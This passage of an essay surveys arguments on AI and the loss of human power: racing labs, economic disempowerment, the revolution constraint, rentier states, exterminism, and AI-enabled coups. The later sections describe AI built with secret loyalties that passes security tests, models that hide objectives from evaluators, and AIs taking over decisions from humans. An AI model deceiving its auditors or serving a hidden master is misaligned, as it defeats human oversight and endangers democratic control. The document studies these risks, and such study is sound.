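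How companies act under pressure is probably better evidence than what their employees say about motives. The Next Web notes that in February 2026 Anthropic abandoned a unilateral commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework. If Lovely's argument is right, we would expect this of a company in a race, even one whose founders left OpenAI to put more emphasis on safety. In a column about the resignation, the researchers Sharma and Monalisa observe that each company can consider itself responsible while the race as a whole is irresponsible.

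### When AI works as intended

Butterick is much less interested in human extinction, which he calls "esoteric", than in AI that rarely malfunctions and obeys its owners. The "extinction" in his title is the end of democratic possibility, which is closer to disempowerment than to human extinction.

He starts from an argument by the political theorist Langdon Winner, who claimed in 1980 that some technologies favour particular political arrangements whatever anyone intends. Winner's example was a mechanical tomato harvester, which was very productive but so expensive that only growers with plenty of capital could buy it. Its success cut the number of tomato growers in California from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973 and put roughly 32,000 people out of work.

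In Butterick's view, AI companies are mainly selling the replacement of labour, and people who lose their economic value will lose political influence as well. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI would make people materially better off. AI companies might provide them with cheap or free services (he calls these "goodies"), which could eventually include necessities such as food and health care. But while the US constitution stops the government from cutting off a critic's unemployment benefits, it doesn't stop a private company from withdrawing its goodies. People who depended on a company might also take its side against an elected government.

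The government could weaken at the same time. Butterick reports that income and payroll taxes supplied 84% of US federal revenue in 2023. If AI caused 30% unemployment, the government would lose much of that revenue just as more people needed help.

The weakest step is probably the move from labour replacement to dependence on private companies. Governments could tax AI companies and distribute the money themselves. Butterick considers it inconceivable that American AI companies would consent to high taxes, but governments don't need a company's consent to tax it. He needs the further claim that companies would be powerful enough to block such a tax. He also describes AI's results so far as middling, so his argument is about what follows if the companies succeed, not a forecast that they will. (He has a professional interest in the subject too, as co-counsel for plaintiffs in several AI cases.)

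The philosopher Chris Bertram shares some of this fear. In *Into the darkness?*, Bertram (2026) doesn't know how real the threat of extinction is, but worries that AI will become "a means of endless tyranny" even if humanity survives. He emphasises surveillance and political manipulation more than job losses.

Lovely and Butterick both blame the drive for profit, but progress on alignment would affect their arguments differently. If engineers learned to make AI systems obey reliably, the risk of accidental extinction would fall. The danger Butterick describes would remain and might grow, since employers would have fewer reasons to keep human workers. An opinion piece in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, raises both concerns, treating loss of control as a real danger but also asking "aligned with whom?"

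### Danger without private profit

Many of the people building AI may not be motivated mainly by money. A developer at a leading lab told Lovely that the heads of these labs typically believe AI will make money unnecessary, and seek profit largely to raise funds. A writer for ZNetwork suspects that each chief executive thinks rivals would abuse the power of superintelligence and that "I alone will be benevolent". The writer is guessing at their motives, but if the guess is right, removing shareholders wouldn't stop these executives from racing.

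Lovely answers that funders attach demands to their money. The same developer added that investors then press for profit. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all began as independent organisations with a mission, and all came to depend on much larger companies. DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017 because they worried about what it would do with their inventions. Google responded by raising their pay and stock awards, and they stayed.

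The most dramatic case is OpenAI in November 2023. Its non-profit board, which had a legal duty to humanity rather than to investors, fired Sam Altman on a Friday. By early Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to him and every OpenAI employee. Most of the staff threatened to accept, and OpenAI announced Altman's return on Wednesday. The firing also disrupted a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion.

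Lovely says later reporting suggested that OpenAI's board fired Altman out of a general mistrust of him, not an immediate worry about AI safety. So although people often describe the episode as profit defeating safety, it's better evidence that a non-profit board can have formal authority and still be unable to use it against the people who supply the money and the labour. A project's legal status therefore doesn't settle who controls it.

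Public ownership might solve that problem by removing private investors, but it wouldn't provide a method of alignment. The Soviet Union is a crude test of whether ending private profit makes dangerous technology safe. It had abolished private ownership of heavy industry but still ran dangerous nuclear and biological programmes. In September 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak plutonium plant after its cooling system failed. The authorities eventually evacuated about 10,000 people and kept the accident secret for decades. In April 1979, a military facility in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, which killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

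The most famous case is Chernobyl, where a reactor exploded in April 1986 during a safety test. Tests in 1983 on another reactor of the same type had shown that inserting the control rods could briefly increase its power. The designers knew this but didn't fix it in time or make the danger clear to the operators.

No shareholder profited from any of these programmes, so abolishing private profit doesn't remove technical danger. But three accidents can't show whether the Soviet system was safer or more dangerous than a capitalist one. Private companies have caused terrible accidents too. In 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India.

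The Soviet nuclear and biological weapons programmes were also part of a contest with the United States. Military rivalry can create the same pressure to hurry that Lovely attributes to profit, including in democracies. Less than two weeks after the explosion at Mayak, a reactor caught fire at Windscale in England. The British state owned the reactor and had built it to make plutonium for bombs.

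A supporter of public ownership could reply that Soviet citizens had no real control over what the state did. Secrecy made the accidents worse, and nobody could vote out the people responsible. This is reasonable, but it shifts the argument from ownership to accountability.

Butterick's own comparison with oil-producing countries suggests the same thing. Venezuela had been a stable democracy since 1958, but Hugo Chávez put loyalists in charge of the national oil company and used its revenue to strengthen his hold on power. Norway also created a state oil company and put the surplus revenue into a fund that now holds more than $2 trillion, and it remained a democracy. Butterick thinks oil wealth has still harmed Norway in some ways, for example by making its government less financially disciplined, and doubts that the United States could easily copy Norway's approach with AI. But both countries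 had state-owned oil, so public ownership can't explain why only one of them became a dictatorship.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

O'Sullivan argues that talk of superintelligence serves the companies building it, though he doesn't try to show that superintelligence is impossible. Executives who warn of catastrophe present themselves as the only people responsible enough to prevent it, and this helps them attract investment and avoid democratic oversight. They also describe the technology as inevitable, so people stop asking whether anyone should build it.

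He also claims that this talk draws attention and resources away from existing harms. His examples include Amazon warehouse workers whose handheld devices monitor their pace, and content moderators traumatized by watching violent and abusive material. Common Dreams quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein as saying that "There is no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the real risk comes from "technofascists".

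Companies may well benefit from frightening people. Common Dreams' *An AI Smarter Than the Humans Running Things Now?* points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own AI systems while the firms were seeking valuations of nearly a trillion dollars. It argues that a rogue agent "doubles as a press release". But a warning can be both profitable and true, and the profit motive doesn't explain everyone who gives one. MIRI wants to ban the product that makes these companies so valuable, and Coxon left before he could benefit from a higher share price.

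The claim about distraction needs different evidence because it depends on people's attention, whatever the companies' motives. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three preregistered survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. (Preregistered means that the researchers committed to their analysis before they saw the data.) Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits.

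The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. Across the experiments, participants were also much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones. This is fairly strong evidence that hearing about extinction does not make ordinary people stop caring about bias or job losses.

The survey is much weaker evidence about governments and funders, who are O'Sullivan's main targets. A respondent can worry about one thing without worrying less about another, but a legislature has limited time and a foundation has limited money. Reading a few headlines is also different from seeing years of news coverage. A proper test of O'Sullivan's claim would examine whether officials or donors who took up extinction risk spent less time or money on present harms than they otherwise would have.

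Erich Grunewald looked for signs of such a shift in *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (2023). He considered evidence such as government policy, online search interest and the funding of groups that work on present harms, and found little sign that those harms had lost attention. But his evidence can't show how much attention they would have received if nobody had talked about extinction.

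O'Sullivan's policy evidence is mixed. He cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which placed its strictest duties on developers of the largest models. But as he acknowledges, the order also covered civil rights, labour and discrimination, and Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act also regulates both present uses and the risks of the most powerful models. Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Security Institute, supports his argument better, since he says its mandate centres on extreme risks. But it's unclear whether its funding would otherwise have gone to warehouse workers or content moderators.

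If attention is limited, work on making AI more capable probably takes far more of it than AI ethics or AI safety does. Lovely cites a 2022 estimate of 400 full-time AI safety researchers and says the main AI ethics conference had fewer than 900 attendees in 2023. Nearly 30,000 researchers attended a single AI conference in 2021. Full-time jobs and conference attendance aren't directly comparable, but the gap is so large that ethics and safety researchers seem to be two small groups beside a huge industry rather than each other's main competitors.

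Some politicians already combine the two concerns. Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants to curb the "greed of the Big Tech oligarchs", pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. O'Sullivan's proposals overlap with this programme. He wants workers to have a say in how employers use algorithms, but he also suggests that developers could be required to demonstrate safety before deployment and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. Someone who feared only extinction would have good reason to support the last two measures.

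## Whether people remain safe once rulers no longer need them

Butterick expects people who lose their economic value to lose their political influence too. Whether he is right depends largely on why governments look after people now. AI that replaces workers might change little if governments act out of principle, but if they act because they need people's work and fear their anger, AI could remove both reasons without malfunctioning.

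### The revolution constraint

In the nineteenth century, the elites of Britain and several other European countries gave the vote to poorer men, and taxes on the elites then rose. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the elites extended the vote mainly to avoid a revolution.

In their model, the poor majority can overthrow the rich and take over the economy, but the upheaval destroys part of it. The poor therefore compare what they would share after a revolution with what they have now. Their ability to revolt limits how much rulers can take from them, and this limit is called the revolution constraint.

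In a simplified version, let $s$ be the share of income that goes to the rich, and $m$ the share that a revolt would destroy. The poor get $1-s$ if they stay quiet and $1-m$ if they revolt, so revolt pays when

$$1-m > 1-s$$

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that a revolution always succeeds. Since real ones often fail, it is worth adding a chance of success, $p$, which isn't in their model. If failed rebels get nothing, revolt pays when

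$$p(1-m) > 1-s$$

Suppose the rich take 60% of income and a revolt would destroy 30%. If the revolt is certain to succeed, the poor would get 70% instead of 40%, so the rulers must concede something. If the chance of success is only 5%, the poor would get 3.5% on average by revolting, so the rulers need not concede anything.

The rulers might then take more. But if they took 99%, the poor would have only 0.01, and a desperate revolt would pay again because 0.035 is larger. A transfer of 2.5% of output would prevent it. So when the chance of success falls from 100% to 5%, the share that rulers must leave to everyone else falls from 70% to 3.5%. (Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) published a correction to their paper, but this arithmetic doesn't depend on the paper's proofs.)

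The formula leaves out how well people live. In an economy 100 times larger than today's, 1% of output would equal everything the world now produces, and people living comfortably on it might not risk their lives for a 5% chance of more. Starving people might revolt even with almost no chance of winning. The model also treats the poor as a single player. Acemoglu and Robinson think rebels could deny a share to anyone who stayed at home, but they set aside the problem Granovetter's thresholds describe, that nobody wants to go first.

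Acemoglu and Robinson's explanation of why elites gave people votes instead of money is especially relevant to AI. If the threat of revolution is rare, the poor don't trust a promise of money, because they know the rich will stop paying as soon as the danger passes. The vote lets the poor set taxes in quiet years too. If the threat is frequent, the rich have to keep paying, so the promise is believable without any change in who rules. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state.

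In the model, nobody can take the vote away once people have it. Acemoglu and Robinson defend this assumption by saying that excluding people becomes relatively hard after political parties have formed. Obedient AI might make it much easier for rulers to exclude them. A government could promise everyone an income while workers can still strike, then break the promise once they can't.

The historical evidence fits the theory fairly well. Britain widened the franchise in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927, and income inequality fell sharply after 1871. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points out that the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany preceded democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands.

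This timing doesn't show whether the reformers were frightened or persuaded. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably also contributed, particularly to votes for women. If changing values helped bring about the reforms, people would keep some protection even after the threat of revolt had gone.

### How AI could remove people's leverage

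*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people influence governments and economies both deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and simply by being needed, because nothing works without their labour. Wages have made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. The paper argues that being needed may matter more than voting, and that people underrate it because they have never seen a society that didn't need them.

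Workers would lose leverage first if employers could replace strikers with AI. Most people would also lose influence as consumers, because they buy most things with their wages. Kulveit and colleagues, like Lovely, expect competition to push even reluctant managers to give AI more control.

A government that depends on taxing its citizens' income has a reason to educate them, keep them healthy and listen to their complaints. If most of its revenue came from AI companies' profits instead, it would lose little revenue by neglecting ordinary citizens.

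A government's need for human soldiers and police also protects people, because it can't do too much harm to the population it recruits them from, and any of them may refuse an order. The mutinies that brought down the tsar could not have happened if machines that obeyed him had guarded Petrograd. AI could also lower the chance of a successful revolt by identifying organisers before a crowd forms. Both effects reduce $p$ in the formula above.

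Nobody has to plot to seize power, as in the gradual loss of influence that Sienicki and Sienicki describe. The beneficiaries might not be a small group of humans, because AI systems could end up making most decisions for the people who nominally own or govern them.

One remedy is for the state to tax AI and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would make people depend on the government just as the government stopped depending on them. Butterick has a similar worry about the "goodies" that companies might hand out, but here the state would be the one able to withdraw the benefits. Rejecting the payments would leave people without wages with even less influence, so the better response is to protect political rights along with incomes.

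*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If robots remained much worse than people at physical work, electricians and nurses could still strike. But their leverage might not help everyone else, because a government could pay a few million indispensable workers well and neglect the rest.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, explain the same danger through incentives. They argue that powerful organisations invest in people who will bring them taxes or profits, or who could threaten their hold on power. Software companies offered engineers high salaries and free laundry because they needed the engineers' skills. Many parents will still want a human teacher for their children, but teachers may lose their jobs anyway if the government no longer gains anything from funding schools. Drago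 and Laine add that a country that taxed AI heavily to give everyone an income might fall behind its rivals.

These incentives are real, but how well people are treated doesn't depend only on whether they are needed. Slaves were essential to the cotton economy of the American South, which gave their owners a reason to keep them alive and working but not to free them. Democracies, meanwhile, spend huge sums on pensioners whose labour they don't need. But pensioners can vote, and the workers who pay for them have parents and expect to grow old themselves. It's unclear how much of this support would survive if hardly anyone worked.

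### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already get much of their money from sources other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states. Drago and Laine named the intelligence curse after the resource curse, the claim that abundant natural resources tend to leave a country with slower growth, more poverty or worse government. They report that oil supplies about 75% of the Saudi government's revenue and 30% of Norway's. In the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, corporate taxes supplied only 11.5% in 2022.

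Their best comparison, taken from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, is between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each for decades. Between 1995 and 2014, both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Oman expanded its public services, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept the money, and infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, down from 263 in 1971.

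So oil money doesn't determine how a ruler treats people. But Oman is less reassuring than it first appears. Eibl and Hertog argue that credible threats of revolt push oil-rich rulers to build welfare states, and Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion in the province of Dhofar. If they are right, the revolution constraint protected Omanis, and AI might weaken that constraint. Drago and Laine expect rulers with AI to detect almost every serious threat, and point out that a ruler who makes concessions under pressure can return to repression later.

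Norway is the best-known counterexample. Drago and Laine quote the economist Steinar Holden, who says Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable bureaucracy and little corruption, long before it found oil. In *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway*, Listhaug (2005) writes that the state created its own oil company and also secured a large income by taxing oil production. Drago and Laine also cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries with strong democracies did not. This suggests that it matters whether democracy is established first, and that existing democracies are more likely to survive AI than the record of the average oil state would imply.

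But Norway's government still needed its citizens, who paid much of the other 70% of its revenue, staffed the ministries and served in the army. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can manage a great deal of unearned money, but not that it can survive once its citizens are economically and militarily useless.

Political scientists also disagree about how general the resource curse is. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, point out that the United States and Canada became major economic powers partly through resource wealth and remained democracies. Oil arguably also helped pay for decades of democracy in Venezuela. Smith and Waldner suggest the curse may apply only in certain places or periods, such as after the oil price rises of the 1970s. Bad government can also cause dependence on oil, since a badly governed country may fail to develop other industries.

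Drago and Laine's example of the Democratic Republic of the Congo has this problem. The country has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But minerals still in the ground don't pay for schools, and the country's long history of war would have made it poor anyway.

The comparison with oil is therefore more useful as a warning than as a forecast. It probably understates the danger in one respect, because oil states still need some workers, soldiers and foreign customers, and their oil will eventually run out. AI might replace the workers and soldiers, and it would keep improving.

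### Exterminism

Drago and Laine mostly worry that rulers would stop investing in people. The writer Peter Frase considers the possibility that rulers would kill people they no longer need. His 2012 Jacobin essay *Four Futures*, which he later expanded into a book, describes four possible futures after full automation that differ in whether resources are plentiful and whether people are equal. He calls the future with scarcity and inequality "exterminism", in which the rich no longer need workers and kill the poor.

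Frase assumes that machines have made labour unnecessary. Under capitalism, he argues, owners and workers have opposing interests but depend on each other. Automation would end owners' dependence on workers while leaving workers without a livelihood. Szetela (2020) quotes his conclusion that the poor would then be "merely a danger and an inconvenience".

He also assumes that the rich would fear the poor. The rich might try to buy the poor off, but he expects concessions to encourage further demands, as he thinks happened with the welfare state. They might instead retreat to gated communities and private islands, but they would still worry that the crowd outside could one day break in. Killing the poor might therefore look to them like the only permanent solution.

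This fear partly conflicts with the arguments about leverage. If AI made revolt permanently hopeless, the poor would no longer be a danger, however much they hated the rich. Frase's rulers must still fear revolt, but they must also be strong enough to attack millions of people without provoking a successful one. This is possible, especially if the rulers think their advantage is temporary.

The argument also depends on scarcity. Frase thinks that if resources were plentiful, the rich might prefer what he calls rentism, in which they own the designs and software that machines use and charge everyone else for access. Poor people would still matter as customers. He expects exterminism to become a danger if environmental damage means that the rich can't keep their standard of living while everyone else has a decent life.

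Finally, the killing must require few people to carry it out. In the essay, Frase suggests that surveillance drones could replace human guards. Rulers planning a mass killing would then need fewer people to cooperate. An AI that could replace soldiers in a coup could probably replace many of them in a massacre too.

Frase calls his four futures simplified types. In Karlin's interview with him, *Futures Shaped by Automation and Catastrophe*, he said that none of them is our destiny, although many readers seemed to find exterminism the most plausible. He also distinguished an overt campaign of genocide from "malign neglect", in which the poor die of disease, climate disasters and wars over resources while the rich protect themselves. According to a review in Commonweal, Frase treats neglect as virtually guaranteed in a very unequal world of severe scarcity, and systematic killing as only possible.

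Neglect requires much less than genocide, because people who can't earn a living will die if nobody pays for their food. Nobody has to fear them, order their deaths or build a weapon. About a million people died in the Irish famine of the 1840s, although most British ministers had no plan to exterminate the Irish. Ireland was then part of one of the richest states in the world, but the British government spent far less on relief than it did on the Crimean War a few years later.

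### The cost of keeping everyone alive

How strong a reason scarcity would give the rich to let people die depends on the cost of supporting those people. Suppose $1,000 a year keeps one person alive. Supporting 8 billion people would then cost $8 trillion a year, about 7% of the roughly $120 trillion of goods and services the world now produces annually. If AI made the economy 100 times larger and the cost per person stayed the same, the share would be about 0.07%.

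The rich might notice the expense if supporting everyone on Earth took 7% of the economy. At 0.07%, someone who owned a thousandth of the economy could pay for it alone and have money left over. The scarcity premise is therefore much less plausible if AI causes enormous growth.

The cost per person might not stay the same, however. A thousand dollars a year is $2.74 a day, which buys bare survival in places where food and shelter are cheap and nothing like it in London or New York. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI companies could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so that necessities became unaffordable in a booming economy. If $N$ people each cost $c$ to support and total output is $Y$, the share of output they need is

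$$\frac{Nc}{Y}$$

If $c$ also rose a hundredfold, the share would go back to 7%. Food is the most likely problem because farming already uses almost half of the world's habitable land, and AI can't make more land. But AI might help farmers grow far more food on less land.

A weak revolution constraint would also give people little protection. In the earlier example, rulers could prevent revolt by leaving everyone else 3.5% of output. Today that would be about $525 per person per year, roughly half of what people need to survive, so they could starve even though revolt would be unprofitable by this calculation. In an economy 100 times larger, the same 3.5% would give each person $52,500 a year. Growth could therefore help people more than a moderate increase in their chance of winning a revolt.

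But people may go without help even when helping them is cheap. Rich countries could already end most extreme poverty for a small part of their income, yet hundreds of millions of people still live in it. This is partly because war and corrupt governments make it hard to get help to people, but rich countries also choose to spend most of their money on themselves. Rulers in a hugely productive economy could make the same choice, even if helping others cost them almost nothing.

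The calculation is also limited because cheap subsistence weakens only the economic motive for killing. A frightened or cruel ruler might still kill people who cost nothing to keep. The Khmer Rouge, for example, didn't kill people to save on the cost of feeding them.

Rulers might still want to keep people alive. Frase himself points out that rich people want power over others as well as goods, and suggests they might hire crowds of servants as status symbols. This would humiliate the servants but give their employers a reason to keep them alive. Other rulers might have friends and relatives among the poor, or dislike watching people starve.

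### Would the owners be safe?

So far the rich have been deciding what happens to everyone else. In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, Borretti argues that the rich would be in a precarious position themselves. He was responding to people who hope to secure their future by buying shares in AI companies before their jobs disappear.

Borretti imagines an economy in which AI and robots do all the work. The state sits at the top because it controls the army and enforces property rights. A thin layer of shareholders sits between the state and the machines, but they don't run the companies, fight or contribute anything else the state needs. In a war, the government might want their factories. If they objected, it could arrest them and change the names on the share certificates, and the machines would go on making missiles.

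Governments today have a reason not to seize people's property. People work and invest less if they expect the state to take what they produce, so a country that respects property usually ends up richer. An obedient AI would work just as well for a new owner, so Borretti thinks this reason would disappear.

States have often taken property from rich people who couldn't defend it. In 2003 Russia arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then its richest man, and the state oil company later acquired most of his company's assets. The case isn't a pure example of Borretti's argument, because Russia still needed plenty of skilled people, but it shows that wealth can offer little protection against a government that controls the police and the courts.

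Borretti says he and his critics disagree mainly about how much political power the rich have. He thinks they have little, and that states would not let companies own autonomous weapons any more than nuclear ones. But the state might depend on a company's AI to run its army, and the company might be able to change whom that AI obeys. The company's leaders would then have much more power than their shares alone give them. Shareholders with no access to the systems would still be vulnerable, including to those leaders.

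Borretti then applies the argument to the government itself. Humans need sleep and think slowly, so in a conflict an AI could organise a counterattack before a president had woken up. States that let AI decide more would beat states that didn't. This would lead to a handover, the deliberate transfer of important decisions from humans to AI systems. Presidents and generals might keep their titles, but he expects their role to become ceremonial.

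This last step needs stronger assumptions than the seizure of shares. It assumes that states compete intensely and that human supervision remains a serious handicap. A government far ahead of its rivals could keep people in charge despite the handicap, and rival governments could agree to do so, as they have agreed to some limits on nuclear weapons. Borretti concedes that an economy combining humans and AI might outperform one run by AI alone. His argument is therefore more convincing about ordinary shareholders than about all humans.

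Even if he is right, people would lose power, which might or might not lead to their extinction. Borretti says people might survive like mice in the walls of a factory. Their survival would then depend on whether the machines cared about them, and he doubts a superintelligence would put up with serving people forever.

### Wealth and taxes after AI

A state that can seize a shareholder's factory could also tax the shareholder and give the money to everyone else. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks such redistribution is fairly likely. His essay *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* replied to Laine, one of the two writers who described the intelligence curse.

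Laine had argued that AI could make the existing distribution of wealth permanent. Once machines did all the work, poor people couldn't get rich by working or starting a company. If everyone also had equally good AI investment advice, all fortunes would grow at the same rate, so whoever was richest at the start would stay richest.

Alexander replies that governments might intervene. If several AI companies balanced each other's power, or if the government had powerful AI of its own, perhaps no group would be strong enough to overthrow the government. Elections could then continue, and voters who tolerate billionaires as a source of economic growth might be less willing to tolerate immortal billionaires who did nothing.

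A tax wouldn't have to confiscate anyone's fortune to reduce inequality. Suppose the rich own a share $w_0$ of all wealth, their wealth grows at a rate $r$ after tax, and total wealth grows at a rate $g$. After $t$ years their share is

$$w_t = w_0\left(\frac{1+r}{1+g}\right)^t$$

If $r$ is 4% and $g$ is 6%, their share halves about every 36 years, even though they keep getting richer. Without the tax, $r$ might equal or exceed $g$, in which case their share would never fall.

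Alexander also gives several reasons why inequality might matter less than Laine expects. Rich people might divide their fortunes among many children. If people settle other planets, most places would have no billionaire, because there are only about 3,000 billionaires and the galaxy has 400 billion stars. Poor people could also become rich by saving. If everyone received $50,000 a year and investments grew a thousandfold annually, someone who invested half of one payment would have $25 million a year later. The largest gap might then be between people born before and after the boom. Alexander calls these ideas weird and unprovable, and returns of that size are no basis for planning.

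Most of his essay is about inequality, which is a separate question from safety. People could live safely and comfortably beside trillionaires if they had secure rights and a small share of an enormous economy, but they could be in great danger even in a fairly equal society if an AI-run state could ignore them. His case for taxation relies on voters still having the power to enact it, and Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they would. Alexander accepts that AI would remove a major reason for governments to serve their citizens, but expects existing democracies to last for at least a while.

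He therefore suggests trying to keep the government democratic and looking now at the written instructions companies give their AI systems. If an AI is instructed to side with the company in a conflict, he thinks a polite letter from the White House could get the instructions changed to favour the US government. That change would protect voters from the company only while voters still controlled the government. The new instructions would need to limit what officials could order the AI to do, and people are better placed to demand those limits while they can still strike, withhold taxes and refuse orders.

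## How a few people could use AI to seize power

Limits on what officials can order an AI to do would matter most if an official tried to take over the state. Until now, anyone attempting a coup has needed help from many people. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove that need and let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of the companies building the most advanced AI.

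The argument concerns AI systems that surpass the top human experts in fields critical for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. It also depends on these systems obeying the plotters. Someone who tried to stage a coup with a misaligned AI might end up helping the AI take over instead.

### Why accomplices matter

In March 1920, right-wing soldiers occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, as chancellor of Germany. Civil servants refused to carry out his orders, the central bank wouldn't give him money, and millions of workers went on strike. He gave up after four days. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Many of the soldiers were slow to act, and enough legislators got inside to vote against martial law. Yoon lifted it after about six hours.

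A simple calculation shows why a plotter would want fewer accomplices. Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of $n$ people, and each of them independently complies with probability $c$. The chance that they all comply is

$$c^n$$

If a plotter needs ten commanders and each is 80% likely to comply, independently of the others, the chance that all ten comply is about 11%. If AI could do the work of eight of them, the plotter would need only two people, and the chance would rise to 64%. There would also be fewer people who might warn somebody. These numbers are only illustrative, because real plotters choose people they trust, and one person's refusal can encourage others to refuse.

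In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball makes a similar point about ordinary government, which has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate and taxpayers to pay. Ball leads a team at OpenAI that studies how free societies could adapt to advanced AI, and he considers concentrated power the largest risk in the long run. OpenAI is one of the companies whose leaders could abuse such power.

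### Loyal workforces, secret loyalties and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues describe three developments that would make a coup easier. One is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Human officials have consciences, careers and legal duties that may conflict with an order, but engineers could build AI officials that put one person's orders above everything else. Such loyalty would be most dangerous in the armed forces, if drones and robots fully replaced soldiers. Armies would probably be cautious about this, but Davidson and colleagues expect competition to push them to hurry. A powerful head of state might also press for military AI that puts his or her commands above the law.

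Even without autonomous weapons, a leader could use loyal AI in government to watch people, censor them, spread propaganda and target political opponents. This could gradually weaken the institutions that limit the leader's power until he or she could ignore them.

An AI system could also be built with a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group against its official users. Davidson and colleagues compare such a system to a human spy, but a spymaster has to recruit spies one at a time, while a company could derive a whole AI workforce from a few compromised systems. The chief executive of an AI company could tell its existing AI workforce to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation could then pass the loyalty on to its successors, and no other human would need to know. Military robots with a secret loyalty might pass every security test, then carry out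 a coup after the army had deployed them.

The Anthropic experiment of January 2024 showed that a model can hide secret instructions during evaluations. A later Anthropic exercise, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), was more encouraging. Researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed was the only team without access to the model's internal workings and training data. However, the objective was to exploit errors in how developers score models, not to serve a person, and nobody had designed it to survive a determined search by experts. The exercise suggests that auditors need deep access, but it doesn't show that they could find a loyalty hidden by a much more capable AI.

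The remaining danger is that a few people might have exclusive access to superhuman capabilities. Senior figures in a company or government could use them to outmanoeuvre rivals, persuade the public, break into computer systems or design weapons. They might at first seem only unusually successful, but could keep gaining power until they were able to stage a coup. The dangers can reinforce each other. Davidson and colleagues think company leaders who have already replaced their employees with loyal AI are especially likely to create AI with secret loyalties, because fewer people would be around to notice.

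### A hypothetical coup

A president who expects to lose the next election could try to stay in power using the AI systems his government has bought for its ministries, police and army. His aides could ask the supplier to change these systems so that they follow him even when a court has ruled against him. Engineers at the company could refuse, or tell a journalist. But if AI does most of the engineering, the chief executive might be able to have the change made without telling them.

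The president then needs a plan. Human planners and lawyers might object that it is illegal, and any of them could warn the opposition. An obedient AI could write the plan, find the weak points in the constitution and prepare the propaganda, so the president would not have to trust anyone else.

Next, the president declares an emergency and postpones the election. The supreme court rules against him, but it has no army, so the outcome depends on whose orders the soldiers and police follow. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners attempting a coup wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. A force of machines loyal to the president would not refuse his orders. Any human soldiers who sided with the court might have to fight those machines.

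A president who controlled the streets would still have to govern. Kapp failed at this stage because of a strike. But if AI could run the tax office, the power stations and the central bank, a strike would do much less harm to the new regime. Davidson and colleagues point out that the ruler could eventually replace even the people who had supported the coup. Revolutionary leaders often purge their allies after winning, and a ruler with AI officials would have fewer allies who could threaten him.

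The president in this story has to prepare for a long time in a country that still has elections, courts and journalists. Feldstein (2026) writes in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* that AI has become a crucial tool of repression, but that it also helps activists to organise and hold governments to account, which makes corruption harder to hide. A coup would therefore be most vulnerable to exposure during the preparation, before the president controlled the machines. Exposure would do less to stop him afterwards, when he no longer needed people's cooperation. The Berlin strikers knew what Kapp had done, but they could defeat him only because he depended on their work.

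### A company that overpowers states

A company might be able to threaten a state without a president's help. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, considers this possibility in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026). Her premise is that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. Software companies already use it to find and repair security flaws that other AI systems could discover. In future, auditors might need it to detect fraud, and armies might need it to defend themselves against other armies' AI. Cotra worries about what would happen if only one company's AI were good enough for these jobs.

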